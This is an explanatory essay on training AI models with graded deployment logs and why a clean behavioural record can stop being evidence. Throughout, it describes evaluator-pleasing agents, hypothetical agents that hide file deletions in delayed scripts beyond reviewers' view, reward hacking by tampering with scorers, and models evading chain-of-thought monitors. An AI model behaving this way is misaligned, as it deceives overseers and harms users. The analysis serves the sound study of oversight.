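# Training AI models on monitored deployment data, and what the behavioural record then shows

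## How records of a model in use become training data

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code. Broadly, a developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, which is called pre-training. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds to requests, which requires judgements about which responses are good. Some of these judgements are about responses to test prompts written by staff, and others are about the model's work for real users. To get the second kind, developers store what users asked and what the model did, and have people or other models assess some of it. They often train the next version on these assessments.

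Training on records of use is appealing because users make requests and notice failures that no laboratory thought to test for. But developers also cite assessments of a model's conduct in these records as evidence that it behaves well, and a model trained on past assessments may have learned to satisfy the assessors. People disagree about how strongly a good record still supports that claim after such training.

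### From a conversation to a grade

The training data comes from deployment logs, which record the requests a model received from real users, including staff, and what it did in response. A chatbot's log is mostly conversation. A coding agent's log also includes tool calls, which are instructions to do things like run a command or edit a file, and their results. Either log may also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

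Companies differ in which logs they may train on. OpenAI uses consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns a setting off, according to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists chats and coding sessions that users have agreed to share, material they send through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and, for a narrower purpose, conversations flagged for safety review. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users who do not opt out. Business and enterprise customers are exempt.

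A grader then scores part of the log. The grader can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. Users do some of the grading when they press a thumbs-up button, and paid reviewers do some too. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. A second account of the investigation, International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, says that reviewers summarise what the user was trying to do in each conversation and then rate several versions of the reply from one to seven. OpenAI wants the replies to have less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. One contractor described guidelines that shift often and have sometimes contradicted one another. Reviewers see no usernames, and OpenAI first runs a filter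 to strip personal details, but a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user appears above the prompt, as Constantin noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, far more than a few hundred people can follow, and OpenAI also uses models as graders. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes reasoning models that search past conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong to cause it, and assign a severity from 0 to 7. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the user reported that everything was gone. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened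 were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave.

Agents need closer monitoring because they can do damage before anyone reads a log. A monitor is a system that reads a model's actions, reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected misconduct. OpenAI uses several layers of monitors, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detectors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool calls, other models investigate the whole transcript, and people respond to the remaining alerts. Anthropic flags Claude Code sessions for safety review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a second review of a batch of flagged sessions, in which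 a model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

### What training does with a score

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the weights, so each saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, may behave differently from the one before it.

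In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs requests with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. If the developer uses scores, they use them before training to choose which answers go into the set.

Reinforcement learning uses the score directly. The model writes answers of its own, a grader rates them, and the update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, in the plain description that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) offers. In the simplest textbook version, each answer changes the weights in proportion to

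(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, ∇ marks the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, r is the score, and b is a baseline such as the average score for that request. If replies to some request average 4 out of 7, a reply rated 6 enters with a factor of +2 and becomes more likely. A reply rated 3 enters with −1 and becomes less likely.

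The formula does not include the grader's reasons, so two replies rated 6 both enter with +2, even if one was rated highly for being correct and the other for sounding confident. Developers can reduce this problem by combining signals. OpenAI, for example, considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The choice and weighting of signals then shape the model's behaviour. Because human ratings are scarce, developers commonly train a reward model, a second model that predicts the rating a person would give, and use its predictions as r.

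### Five routes from the log to the next model

Developers can use user reactions as rewards. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The coding company Cursor turns user responses into rewards fast enough to ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists earlier work that inferred satisfaction from what users wrote, using free-form comments, the length of their replies, or classifiers run over their messages.

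Approved answers from the log can be used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Coding assistants produce such examples in normal use, because a programmer who keeps a suggestion has in effect approved it. The data GitHub collects include outputs that the user accepted or modified, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

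A thumbs-down, a poor rating or a monitor's alert can become a low score, which reinforcement learning uses to make the flagged answer less likely. The penalty can also apply to individual tokens. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet, wants only yes or no, receives a full sentence and complains. For each token in the answer, the method calculates the natural log of its probability with the complaint in the model's context, then subtracts the natural log of its original probability. If the complaint cut the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.60 to 0.05, the result would be about −2.5, and training would discourage that token. Tokens that the complaint makes more probable get positive values, and training reinforces them.

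Developers can turn an incident into a test by reconstructing the situation in which a model misbehaved, measuring how new checkpoints act in it, and working on the model until the results improve. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with failures it had seen in staff use of a long-running agent. Even if the log never enters the training data, the judgement about what went wrong can still affect the model through the developer's choice of which changes to keep.

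Finally, a developer can use logs to train only the monitor. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that flagged prompts and responses could improve the company's abuse detection systems, "though not the models themselves". Training the monitor does not change the weights of the model that people use, so it cannot teach that model what its graders reward, unless the developer also uses the improved monitor's verdicts to train the model.

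Feedback training means training a model on graded or flagged deployment logs, or on tests built from them. It includes all of these routes except the training of monitors.

### Why developers want a clean record

A model's behavioural record is the body of graded or monitored conduct that people cite as evidence of how it will behave. The record matters most when a developer is deciding how much freedom to allow the model. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from closed-off research to practical use by staff, and another before public release. The company now monitors its most advanced models across most internal and external settings, so evidence about a model's conduct accumulates as it moves through these stages.

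Anthropic relied partly on a record of this kind in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In the older manual mode, the agent had to ask the user to approve individual actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, and the agent otherwise carries on by itself. Anthropic cited a controlled study, attacks by hired testers, and the flagged sessions that its model had re-graded. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, turned up in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Several weeks after restoring limited staff access to its long-running agent, OpenAI likewise reported that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since.

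Developers sometimes use the same kind of user rating both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped to train the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Before launch, OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, in a type of trial that compares models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other measures. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model had become markedly sycophantic, flattering people and validating their doubts and anger.

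### The argument against relying on the record

The case for doubting a record after feedback training depends on the difference between conduct and disposition. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. One example is evaluator-pleasing, in which the model does what it expects the grader to approve, even where that differs from what the developer or user wants. A retrained model may have exactly the aims its developer intended, but according to this argument, the record does not show that it does.

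For example, reviewers of a coding agent might give a low score to every session whose log shows the agent deleting a user's files without asking. The developer would then train the next checkpoint on those scores.

1. Grades carry information about what overseers see and approve. The marks fall on unrequested deletions, which tells against deletion, and they fall only on deletions that appear in the log. If the agent leaves behind a script that removes the files an hour after the session ends, no mark follows. Across thousands of sessions, the pattern of marks therefore reflects the reviewers' standards and also the limits of their view.

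2. Training on the grades strengthens whatever scores well, good or not. An agent might ask before deleting because the user may need the files, or because visible deletions cost points. Either tendency earns the same mark and receives the same reinforcement. If the reviewers also happen to favour confident summaries of the work, the summaries become more confident, including the inaccurate ones.

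3. On graded cases, a model that pleases the grader and a model with the intended aims act alike. In the sessions that reviewers read, both agents ask first. They would part company over the delayed script, which the evaluator-pleasing agent has no reason to avoid, and no reviewer sees that.

4. The same graders, or similar ones, produce the later record. Once the new checkpoint is in use, the developer collects fresh logs and gives them to reviewers who follow the same guidelines, or to a model that learned to grade from the reviewers' earlier marks. They look at the same kinds of evidence and approve of the same things as before.

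5. So a clean later record cannot tell the two models apart. Unrequested deletions have vanished from the logs, as they would have done with either agent. Someone who thought the two equally likely before reading the record has no reason to favour one of them afterwards.

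## What it means for a behavioural record to be contaminated

Philosophers have studied how a thing's conduct can fail to match its disposition, mostly using examples about glasses and electrical wires. These examples apply quite well to coding agents that act alike for different reasons.

### Tendencies that do not show

A fragile glass tends to break when something strikes it, but it is fragile even if nothing ever does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object doesn't have to do anything to have the dispositions it has. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus condition, such as a blow, and a manifestation, such as breaking. For the coding agent, the stimulus might be a task that would go faster without some of the user's files, and the manifestation would be deleting them without asking.

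On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. We could then test for the disposition by bringing about C and watching what the object does. In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample, a live wire connected to a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but anyone who tests it finds no current. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) added a sorcerer who would cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass the moment anyone struck it. The glass is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses, yet it would survive the blow.

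Packing material also keeps a glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask. They also describe mimics, which produce a disposition's usual result in an object that lacks the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, even though it is not fragile.

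A model under review can resemble any of these objects. If an agent tends to delete files but refrains when reviewers will see it, the review masks the tendency. If it asks permission only because graders approve, its tendency to please graders mimics care for the user's files. Testing can also change the disposition being tested, as it does with Martin's device. If a monitor catches a fault and the developer trains on the alert, the next checkpoint may lack the disposition that the test revealed.

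Packing protects a glass from the outside, whereas a model's restraint comes from the same weights as the tendency it holds back. Philosophers disagree about whether an object with this kind of built-in protection still has the disposition. Choi argues that an object is not fragile if its own structure would remove its fragility at the moment of a blow, and several others reject that view. Developers can describe what they need to know without settling the dispute by making the condition more specific, as Lewis suggested for the packed glass. They can say that the agent is disposed to delete files when reviewers cannot see it, but not when they can.

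Another analysis, by Manley and Wasserman, fits behavioural records especially well. They propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where each case is a scenario specific enough to settle everything that affects the outcome. Critics reply that nobody knows how to count or weight an infinite set of cases, and developers have similar difficulty deciding which situations a safety record should cover. Still, on this analysis a record is a sample of cases, and it is a good guide to the proportion only if whatever brought the cases into the sample does not also affect the conduct. Suppose reviewers see 90% of the sessions in which deletion would be convenient, and the agent deletes files without asking in none of the reviewed sessions and half of the unreviewed ones. The true rate is 5%, but the record shows zero. If the developer stopped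 reviewing and the agent then behaved in every session as it had in the unreviewed ones, the rate would rise to 50%.

### When a clean record stops being evidence

A clean record supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the first made the record more likely. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(clean record | intended aims) / P(clean record | evaluator-pleasing)

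Suppose that before any feedback training, an agent with the intended aims has a 90% chance of getting through a month without a flagged deletion. An agent that aims to please evaluators, but has not yet learned what they look for, has a 30% chance. A clean month then triples the odds in favour of the intended aims. After the developer trains on the flags, either agent has a 99% chance of a clean month, so another clean month does not change the odds.

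The record is contaminated when it loses some of its power to distinguish good conduct from evaluator-pleasing because the developer trained the model on the judgements that make up the record. Contamination comes in degrees, since training may lower the ratio from 3 to 1.5 rather than to 1. It affects clean entries much more than bad ones, since an unrequested deletion that reviewers catch after training is still strong evidence of a fault. It also depends on the checkpoint. Logs from January, graded before anyone trained on them, are still as reliable a guide to the January model as they were before the training.

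Training that contaminates the record may still have removed the fault completely. A developer can have good reason to trust the result from knowing that the method usually does this, but the clean month does not strengthen that reason.

Any finite record fits more than one disposition, with or without feedback training. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this with "quus", an operation that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their record fits both addition and quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models, and argues that we have no reason to expect a disposition or probability distribution formed on one domain to extend correctly beyond it. That argument counts equally against trusting a calculator,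 but feedback training adds a more specific problem. Reviewers mark only the behaviour they look at, so any faults that survive training will tend to be in behaviour the record doesn't cover.

### Changed conditions, recognised tests and reward hacking

Several other problems can make a good record misleading, and they call for different remedies.

Contamination differs from a change in the conditions of use. An agent with an excellent record on hobby programming projects may do badly on a hospital's database simply because the work is different. The old record is still accurate about the old work, and the developer can fill the gap by collecting logs from the hospital. New logs do not fix a contaminated record as long as the graders assessing them apply the same standards and have the same view of the agent's behaviour.

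Contamination can occur without evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness can also distort a record when no grades from that record were used in training. An agent whose reviewers favour confident summaries may learn to write them in both tests and real use, without reasoning about graders. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes sycophancy in these terms, as a simple but undesirable habit that is an easy way to reduce training error when feedback is flawed. Disguising a test as real work would catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises tests, but it would not reveal the habit of confident summaries to a grader who likes them.

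Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the score's designers did not intend. *Misalignment classifiers* points to cases, collected by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which agents tampered with the scoring program instead of improving their solutions. A log may show this behaviour plainly, and a reviewer can then flag it. Contamination begins if the developer trains on the flags, because later logs without visible tampering could come from an agent that has stopped or from one that tampers less obviously. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also distinguishes ordinary exploitation of a flawed score from behaviour that takes the evaluator into account, in which the model responds to the training situation as well as the task.

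### Goodhart, Campbell and the Texarkana tests

Economists and social scientists have noticed that a measure can lose its value once people act on it. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate an apparently stable relationship between the quantity of money in Britain, incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited the finding to argue for dropping direct controls on lending, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for the main measure of money. Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) gave the law its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

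In a paper first published in 1976, the psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. For example, police forces under pressure to raise the proportion of crimes solved corrupted the statistic by failing to record some complaints, or by waiting to record them until they had solved the crime. The pressure also distorted justice, because burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago distrusted the city's voting figures, despite elaborate precautions against fraud, but trusted its census figures, which had few. Campbell thought the best explanation was that jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while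 until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

Campbell's two claims apply separately to models. Feedback training can make the record less informative, and it can make the model's conduct worse, for example by teaching it to write confident but inaccurate summaries. The first can happen without the second, so a model may behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to assess. The police in Campbell's cases knew which figures their superiors wanted. Training can distort a model's record without any such knowledge, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

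Campbell's clearest illustration came from Texarkana, where private contractors tutored disadvantaged children and were paid according to how much each child's test scores rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, but most people thought the practice was a scandal. Campbell described tutoring children on similar questions from other tests as still under debate.

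The two practices in Texarkana correspond to two things a model can learn. It can learn particular test items, for instance if a test and its answers leak into the pre-training text. Its score then overstates its ability, and the tester can fix the problem by writing new questions. It can also learn the grader's standard, meaning the features of an answer that earn approval. New questions do not fix this, because the same grader will reward the same features in the new answers. For the same reason, collecting ten thousand new sessions from the retrained coding agent does not fix the problem if the developer still judges them by the old standard.

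Learning the standard is harmless if the standard is right and the grader sees everything relevant. Pleasing the grader is then the same as doing the job well, so there is no difference between them that could be missing from the record. Problems arise when what earns approval differs from what the developer or user wants, which is also when an uncontaminated record would have been most useful.

### Two agents with the same log

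Suppose a developer finds that a coding agent deletes files without asking, and trains two copies of it by slightly different methods. The first copy, the repaired agent, now checks whether the user might still need the files. The second, the masked agent, checks whether the deletion will appear in the log. In their first ten thousand sessions, the two produce identical logs with no unrequested deletions.

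Nobody could identify the masked agent from these logs. *Misalignment classifiers* makes the general point that whether a log shows intentional misalignment depends on both the log and the agent that produced it. The same wrong answer may be a deception from one agent and a mistake from another. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, similarly argues that different internal organisations can produce the same output, so evaluators' approval of a model's outputs is not enough to establish that it is aligned.

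Lewis holds that a disposition has a causal basis, a property of the object that, together with the stimulus, causes the response. Two glasses can break under the same blow because of different properties. Similarly, both agents ask before a visible deletion, but different features of their weights cause them to ask, so a change of circumstances may disable one cause but not the other.

| Later situation | Repaired agent | Masked agent |
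|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks, with the same reviewers reading the log | Asks | Asks |
| A script could remove the files an hour after the log ends | Asks before writing it | Writes it without asking |
| The instructions say that graders will deduct marks for questions | Leaves the files alone or asks anyway | Deletes them |
| The work moves to database records, which reviewers have never marked | Probably asks | May delete them |

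Experimenters could never tell the agents apart by collecting more sessions like those in the first row. They can tell such models apart by creating situations in which the grader's approval and the user's interest conflict. A real model could also fall between the two if training repaired the fault in familiar situations and masked it in others.

Managers face a human version of this problem. Suppose a warehouse clerk skips safety checks, is reprimanded, and then has a spotless month. The manager may reasonably trust the clerk, but mostly for reasons outside that month's inspection sheets. The clerk has worked elsewhere, colleagues see the clerk when the manager is away, and the manager has long experience of how people tend to respond to reprimands. If the manager had only a sheet filled in during announced inspections, the spotless month would mean much less. A reprimand also leaves the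 clerk to work out how to change, whereas feedback training adjusts a model's weights directly.

A pupil who prepares for an examination with past papers is a closer match. The pupil learns some mathematics, and also learns which topics the examiners like and how they award marks for working. Memorised answers won't help on a new paper by the same examiners, but knowing their habits still will. An employer who needs the mathematics might find out how much of each the pupil has learned. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* reports that gains on American tests with high stakes for schools do not appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes, which suggests that the difference can be large.

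### If all learning comes from feedback

A developer who finds an agent deleting files should correct it, and the correction alone does not contaminate the behavioural record. The record is contaminated only when the developer uses the same judgements both to change the model and to show that the change worked.

The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models, meaning models whose aims differ from the intended ones. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of these pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of these also pass. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the model that finally passes has a 9 in 18 (50%) chance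 of being aligned.

The developer could instead penalise failure on the test during training. The post assumes that a tiny change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass the test while leaving it misaligned. Training would then probably produce that change, every model would pass, and the chance of alignment would stay near 10%. The post compares this with looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate "I want a million pounds". Asking strangers in the street will find a French speaker, but putting up a poster beforehand that announces the phrase and the prize will find someone with a translation program.

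The figure of 10% depends on the assumption that hiding a fault is much easier than repairing it. Suppose instead that training repairs 27 of the 81 misaligned models that would have failed, and only teaches the other 54 to pass. Then 37 of the 100 models are aligned. If training repaired 40 of the 81, it would do about as well as throwing models away, and waste far fewer. Feedback training may work this well or better. But all 100 models pass in every version of the example, so a pass is no evidence of whether any one of them is aligned. The developer needs evidence from outside the test to know whether the right figure is 10%, 37% or 50%.

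*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, objects to treating training measures and test measures as separate kinds. Almost any training objective already correlates somewhat with alignment, and the reply argues that some measures are more useful in training while others are better held in reserve. This seems right, and it means a developer can train on many kinds of feedback as long as some other source of evidence remains. Using a test to choose between models also carries some risk, because the test gradually loses its value as developers reuse it. The original post argues that this is a much smaller problem than training on the test.

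### When conduct under grading is enough

Pleasing evaluators is a disposition too, and a clean record can be excellent evidence of it. If the masked agent never deletes a file while reviewers are watching, the record correctly predicts what the agent will do while they are watching. Someone might therefore say that the record is still as informative as before, and that people have only misdescribed what it measures.

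An experiment in *Propensities Please* (2026) shows what such a record can predict. Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant for a fitness programme with an unattractive cancellation policy. The prompt told it to pursue membership growth without regard for honesty, and warned that evaluators who found evidence of this aim would send it back for retraining. A customer then asked about drawbacks. In the monitored condition, the model chose the dishonest option in only 3 of 100 conversations, and in 99 of the 100 it gave oversight as the main reason for its choice in its chain of thought. Because the aim came from the prompt, the result does not indicate how often ordinary models have such aims. But 3% would be a reasonable forecast of the model's rate of dishonesty for a company that planned to keep monitoring every sale in the same way, while the model's stated reason would warn a company planning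 to stop monitoring that the forecast might not hold.

Good behaviour under grading is enough when the grading will continue and covers everything that could do harm. If a competent solicitor reads each letter a model drafts in full before posting it, the client may not care whether the model would be as careful without that check. Good behaviour under grading is not enough when harm can happen outside the log, when the graders cannot judge the work, or when a developer cites the record as a reason to supervise less, because the model earned that record under the existing supervision. For instance, the auto mode sessions that Anthropic reviewed are evidence about Claude Code with its classifier in place, and would be much weaker evidence for switching the classifier off.

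## What a falling rate of flagged behaviour does and does not show

Developers more often see flags become rarer from one checkpoint to the next than disappear entirely, and they have to decide how much of the fall reflects better conduct. The answer can affect training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks misalignment flags across reinforcement learning steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify the training.

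A flag requires both a fault and a monitor that detects it, so flags can become rarer because there are fewer faults or because the monitor detects a smaller share of them.

### Seventy-four flags for a hundred faults

In an invented example, a coding agent commits 100 faults in every 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply or action. In 80 of them it deletes a user's files without asking and the log records the deletion. The monitor catches 90% of these. In the other 20 it leaves a script that deletes the files after the session ends, and the monitor catches 10%. On average the monitor raises 72 flags for visible deletions and 2 for scripts, or 74 in all.

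More generally, if faults of kind i occur at rate rᵢ and the monitor catches each one with probability cᵢ, then

expected flags = r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … = Σ rᵢcᵢ

The developer now trains on the flags, and visible deletions drop from 80 to 8. The table gives four possibilities for the scripts, all with the same monitor. The last column shows how many faults the developer would infer if it assumed the monitor still catches 74% of them.

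| Scripts per 100,000 turns | All faults | Flags | Share of faults caught | Faults inferred from the old 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, before training | 100 | 74 | 74% | 100 |
| Fall to 2 | 10 | 7.4 | 74% | 10 |
| Stay at 20 | 28 | 9.2 | 33% | 12.4 |
| Rise to 40 | 48 | 11.2 | 23% | 15.1 |
| Rise to 92 | 100 | 16.4 | 16% | 22.2 |

The number of deletions made by scripts might fall to 2 if training taught the agent to respect users' files in general. It might stay at 20 if training changed only the behaviour that was penalised. It would rise if the agent began to do out of sight some of what it used to do in view, and hidden faults have grown in this way in some experiments. If it rose to 92, scripted deletions would have replaced all 72 of the deletions that disappeared from the log, so users would lose files as often as before even though flags had fallen by 78%.

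If scripts stay at 20 or rise to 40, the agent has improved, but faults have fallen by less than flags. With 20 scripts, flags fall by 88% and faults by 72%. With 40, flags fall by 85% and faults by 52%. In every row the developer can correctly conclude that visible deletions have become much rarer, which may matter a great deal to users, but the percentage fall in flags does not apply to all faults.

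A developer who knows that the monitor misses some faults might try to correct for this by dividing the flags by 0.74. Epidemiologists make the same kind of correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the formula as

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. If there are no false alarms, specificity is 1 and the formula reduces to dividing by the sensitivity. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates tracking an epidemic, notes that the estimate is unbiased in large samples if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay constant.

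In the invented example, the monitor's overall detection rate changes even though it still detects each kind of fault as well as before. The original 74% was an average over a mixture in which four out of five faults were visible deletions, and training removed most of those. A correction that still assumes 74% gives about 12 faults instead of the actual 28 if scripts stay at 20, and about 22 instead of 100 if scripts rise to 92.

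False alarms make the rate harder to interpret because faults are so rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged one clean turn in 10,000 would add about 10 flags per 100,000 turns, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes in the table. OpenAI suggested that a difference in false positives might explain why GPT-5.5 appeared to pretend to be human and give overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, replied that a developer without time to investigate the flaws in a measurement has to assume the worst case.

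Real developers also don't know their catch rates for faults that nobody has found. Over five months, OpenAI ran a monitor on tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found other incidents too. That is good evidence about its catch rate for the kinds of fault that employees notice. But if the colleagues in the invented example noticed only visible deletions, they would find that the monitor had caught about 90% of the faults they reported, whichever row of the table was true.

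### Cured, or better at pleasing

Suppose the developer is considering two explanations of the fall. Either training cured the agent and scripts are down to 2, or the agent learned to please its graders and scripts are still at 20. As with the clean month earlier, the developer can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds of a cure by the probability of the count under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

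In 100,000 turns, the expected number of flags is 7.4 if the agent is cured and 9.2 if it has learned to please, but actual counts vary by chance. If faults are rare and independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k flags when the average is m is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. Eight flags would then have a probability of 13.6% under the first explanation and 12.9% under the second. The ratio is 1.06, so a developer who began at 50% confidence in a cure should end at about 51%.

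A longer record would help distinguish the two explanations if the developer knew the catch rates. Over a million turns, the developer would expect an average of 74 flags if the cure were real and 92 under the other explanation. A count of 74 would be about 6.6 times as likely under the cure, which would raise 50% confidence in it to 87%. A shorter record is enough to provide evidence against the worst outcome in the table. Eight flags in 100,000 turns are about 14 times as likely if scripts have fallen to 2 as if they have risen to 92.

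However, the agent that learned to please may also have learned to write scripts that are harder to recognise. Suppose the monitor now catches 1% of them instead of 10%. The 20 scripts then produce an average of 0.2 flags, the same as 2 scripts did at the old rate. Both explanations now predict an average of 7.4 flags in total, so any given count is as likely under one as under the other. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the count doesn't change the odds, whether it covers a hundred thousand turns or a hundred million. To tell the explanations apart, the developer needs an observation that is more likely under one than the other, such as the result of a search for leftover scripts on users' machines.

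### When the monitor improves too

Developers can reply that monitors also improve between versions. A better monitor finds a larger share of faults, so if flags fall while the monitor is improving, faults may have fallen even more than flags did.

The reply has some merit. Suppose the developer introduces a new monitor along with the new checkpoint, and it catches 95% of visible deletions and 50% of scripts. It would raise 8.6 flags per 100,000 turns if scripts had fallen to 2 per 100,000, and 53.6 if they had risen to 92. The old monitor would have raised 7.4 and 16.4. A low count from the new monitor is therefore much more reassuring, because a rise in scripts would increase the count far more than it would have with the old one.

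This depends on the new monitor being better at spotting faults that are hard to see, and a newer model is not always a better grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave successive versions of several AI judges the same machine-learning research proposals to score. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and with the same pass mark the two reached different pass-or-fail verdicts on 33% of the proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. Scoring proposals is different from spotting misconduct, and the same Mistral model could tell good work from bad when it reviewed code, so a developer would have to test a new monitor on the kind of log it will read.

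The monitored model also changes. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a system card in which OpenAI reports that a newer model was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A monitor can therefore get better at catching old faults while its catch rate for the new checkpoint falls.

Comparing the old monitor's count with the new monitor's mixes up changes in the agent with changes in the monitor. The developer can separate them by rescoring, or running the new monitor over the stored logs from before training. In the invented example, the new monitor would raise 86 flags on those logs, where the old one raised 74. The 12 extra flags are entirely due to the monitor, because the logs are the same. The developer can then compare 86 with the new monitor's count for the new checkpoint.

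If scripts stayed at 20, that count would be 17.6, a fall of 80%, which is closer to the true fall of 72% than the old monitor's 88%. If scripts rose to 92, the rescored comparison would show a fall of 38%. The number of faults has not changed in this case, so 38% is still wrong, but it is much closer than 78%. Rescoring puts both checkpoints on the same scale but doesn't reveal the faults that the new monitor misses.

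The developer also cannot reliably replace rescoring with a conversion factor. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than Gemma 3 did, so no single adjustment could turn one model's scores into the other's. They recommend adjusting old scores only if the new judge's scores are generally higher or lower than the old judge's. If the new judge also ranks the items differently, the developer should rescore them or keep the old judge. If its scores no longer separate good items from bad, the developer should not use the new judge.

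Rescoring also requires good records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to store the grader's version and threshold with each reviewed sample, so that they can trace a change in the rate to the model, the traffic or the scoring rule. Silently replacing the model behind a grader makes the record unreliable, even if the model's public name stays the same. If the developer built the new monitor from incidents in the old logs, it may also detect the old checkpoint's faults better than the new one's, and so exaggerate the improvement.

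### What the mixture of flags reveals

The mix of faults among the flags can be more informative than the total. Before training, scripts accounted for 2 of the old monitor's 74 flags, or 3%. If the scripts themselves fell from 20 to 2 per 100,000 turns, their share of the flags would still be 3%. Their share would be 22% if they stayed at 20, 36% if they rose to 40 and 56% if they rose to 92. A developer who saw only that the total had dropped to between 7 and 17 could miss this shift.

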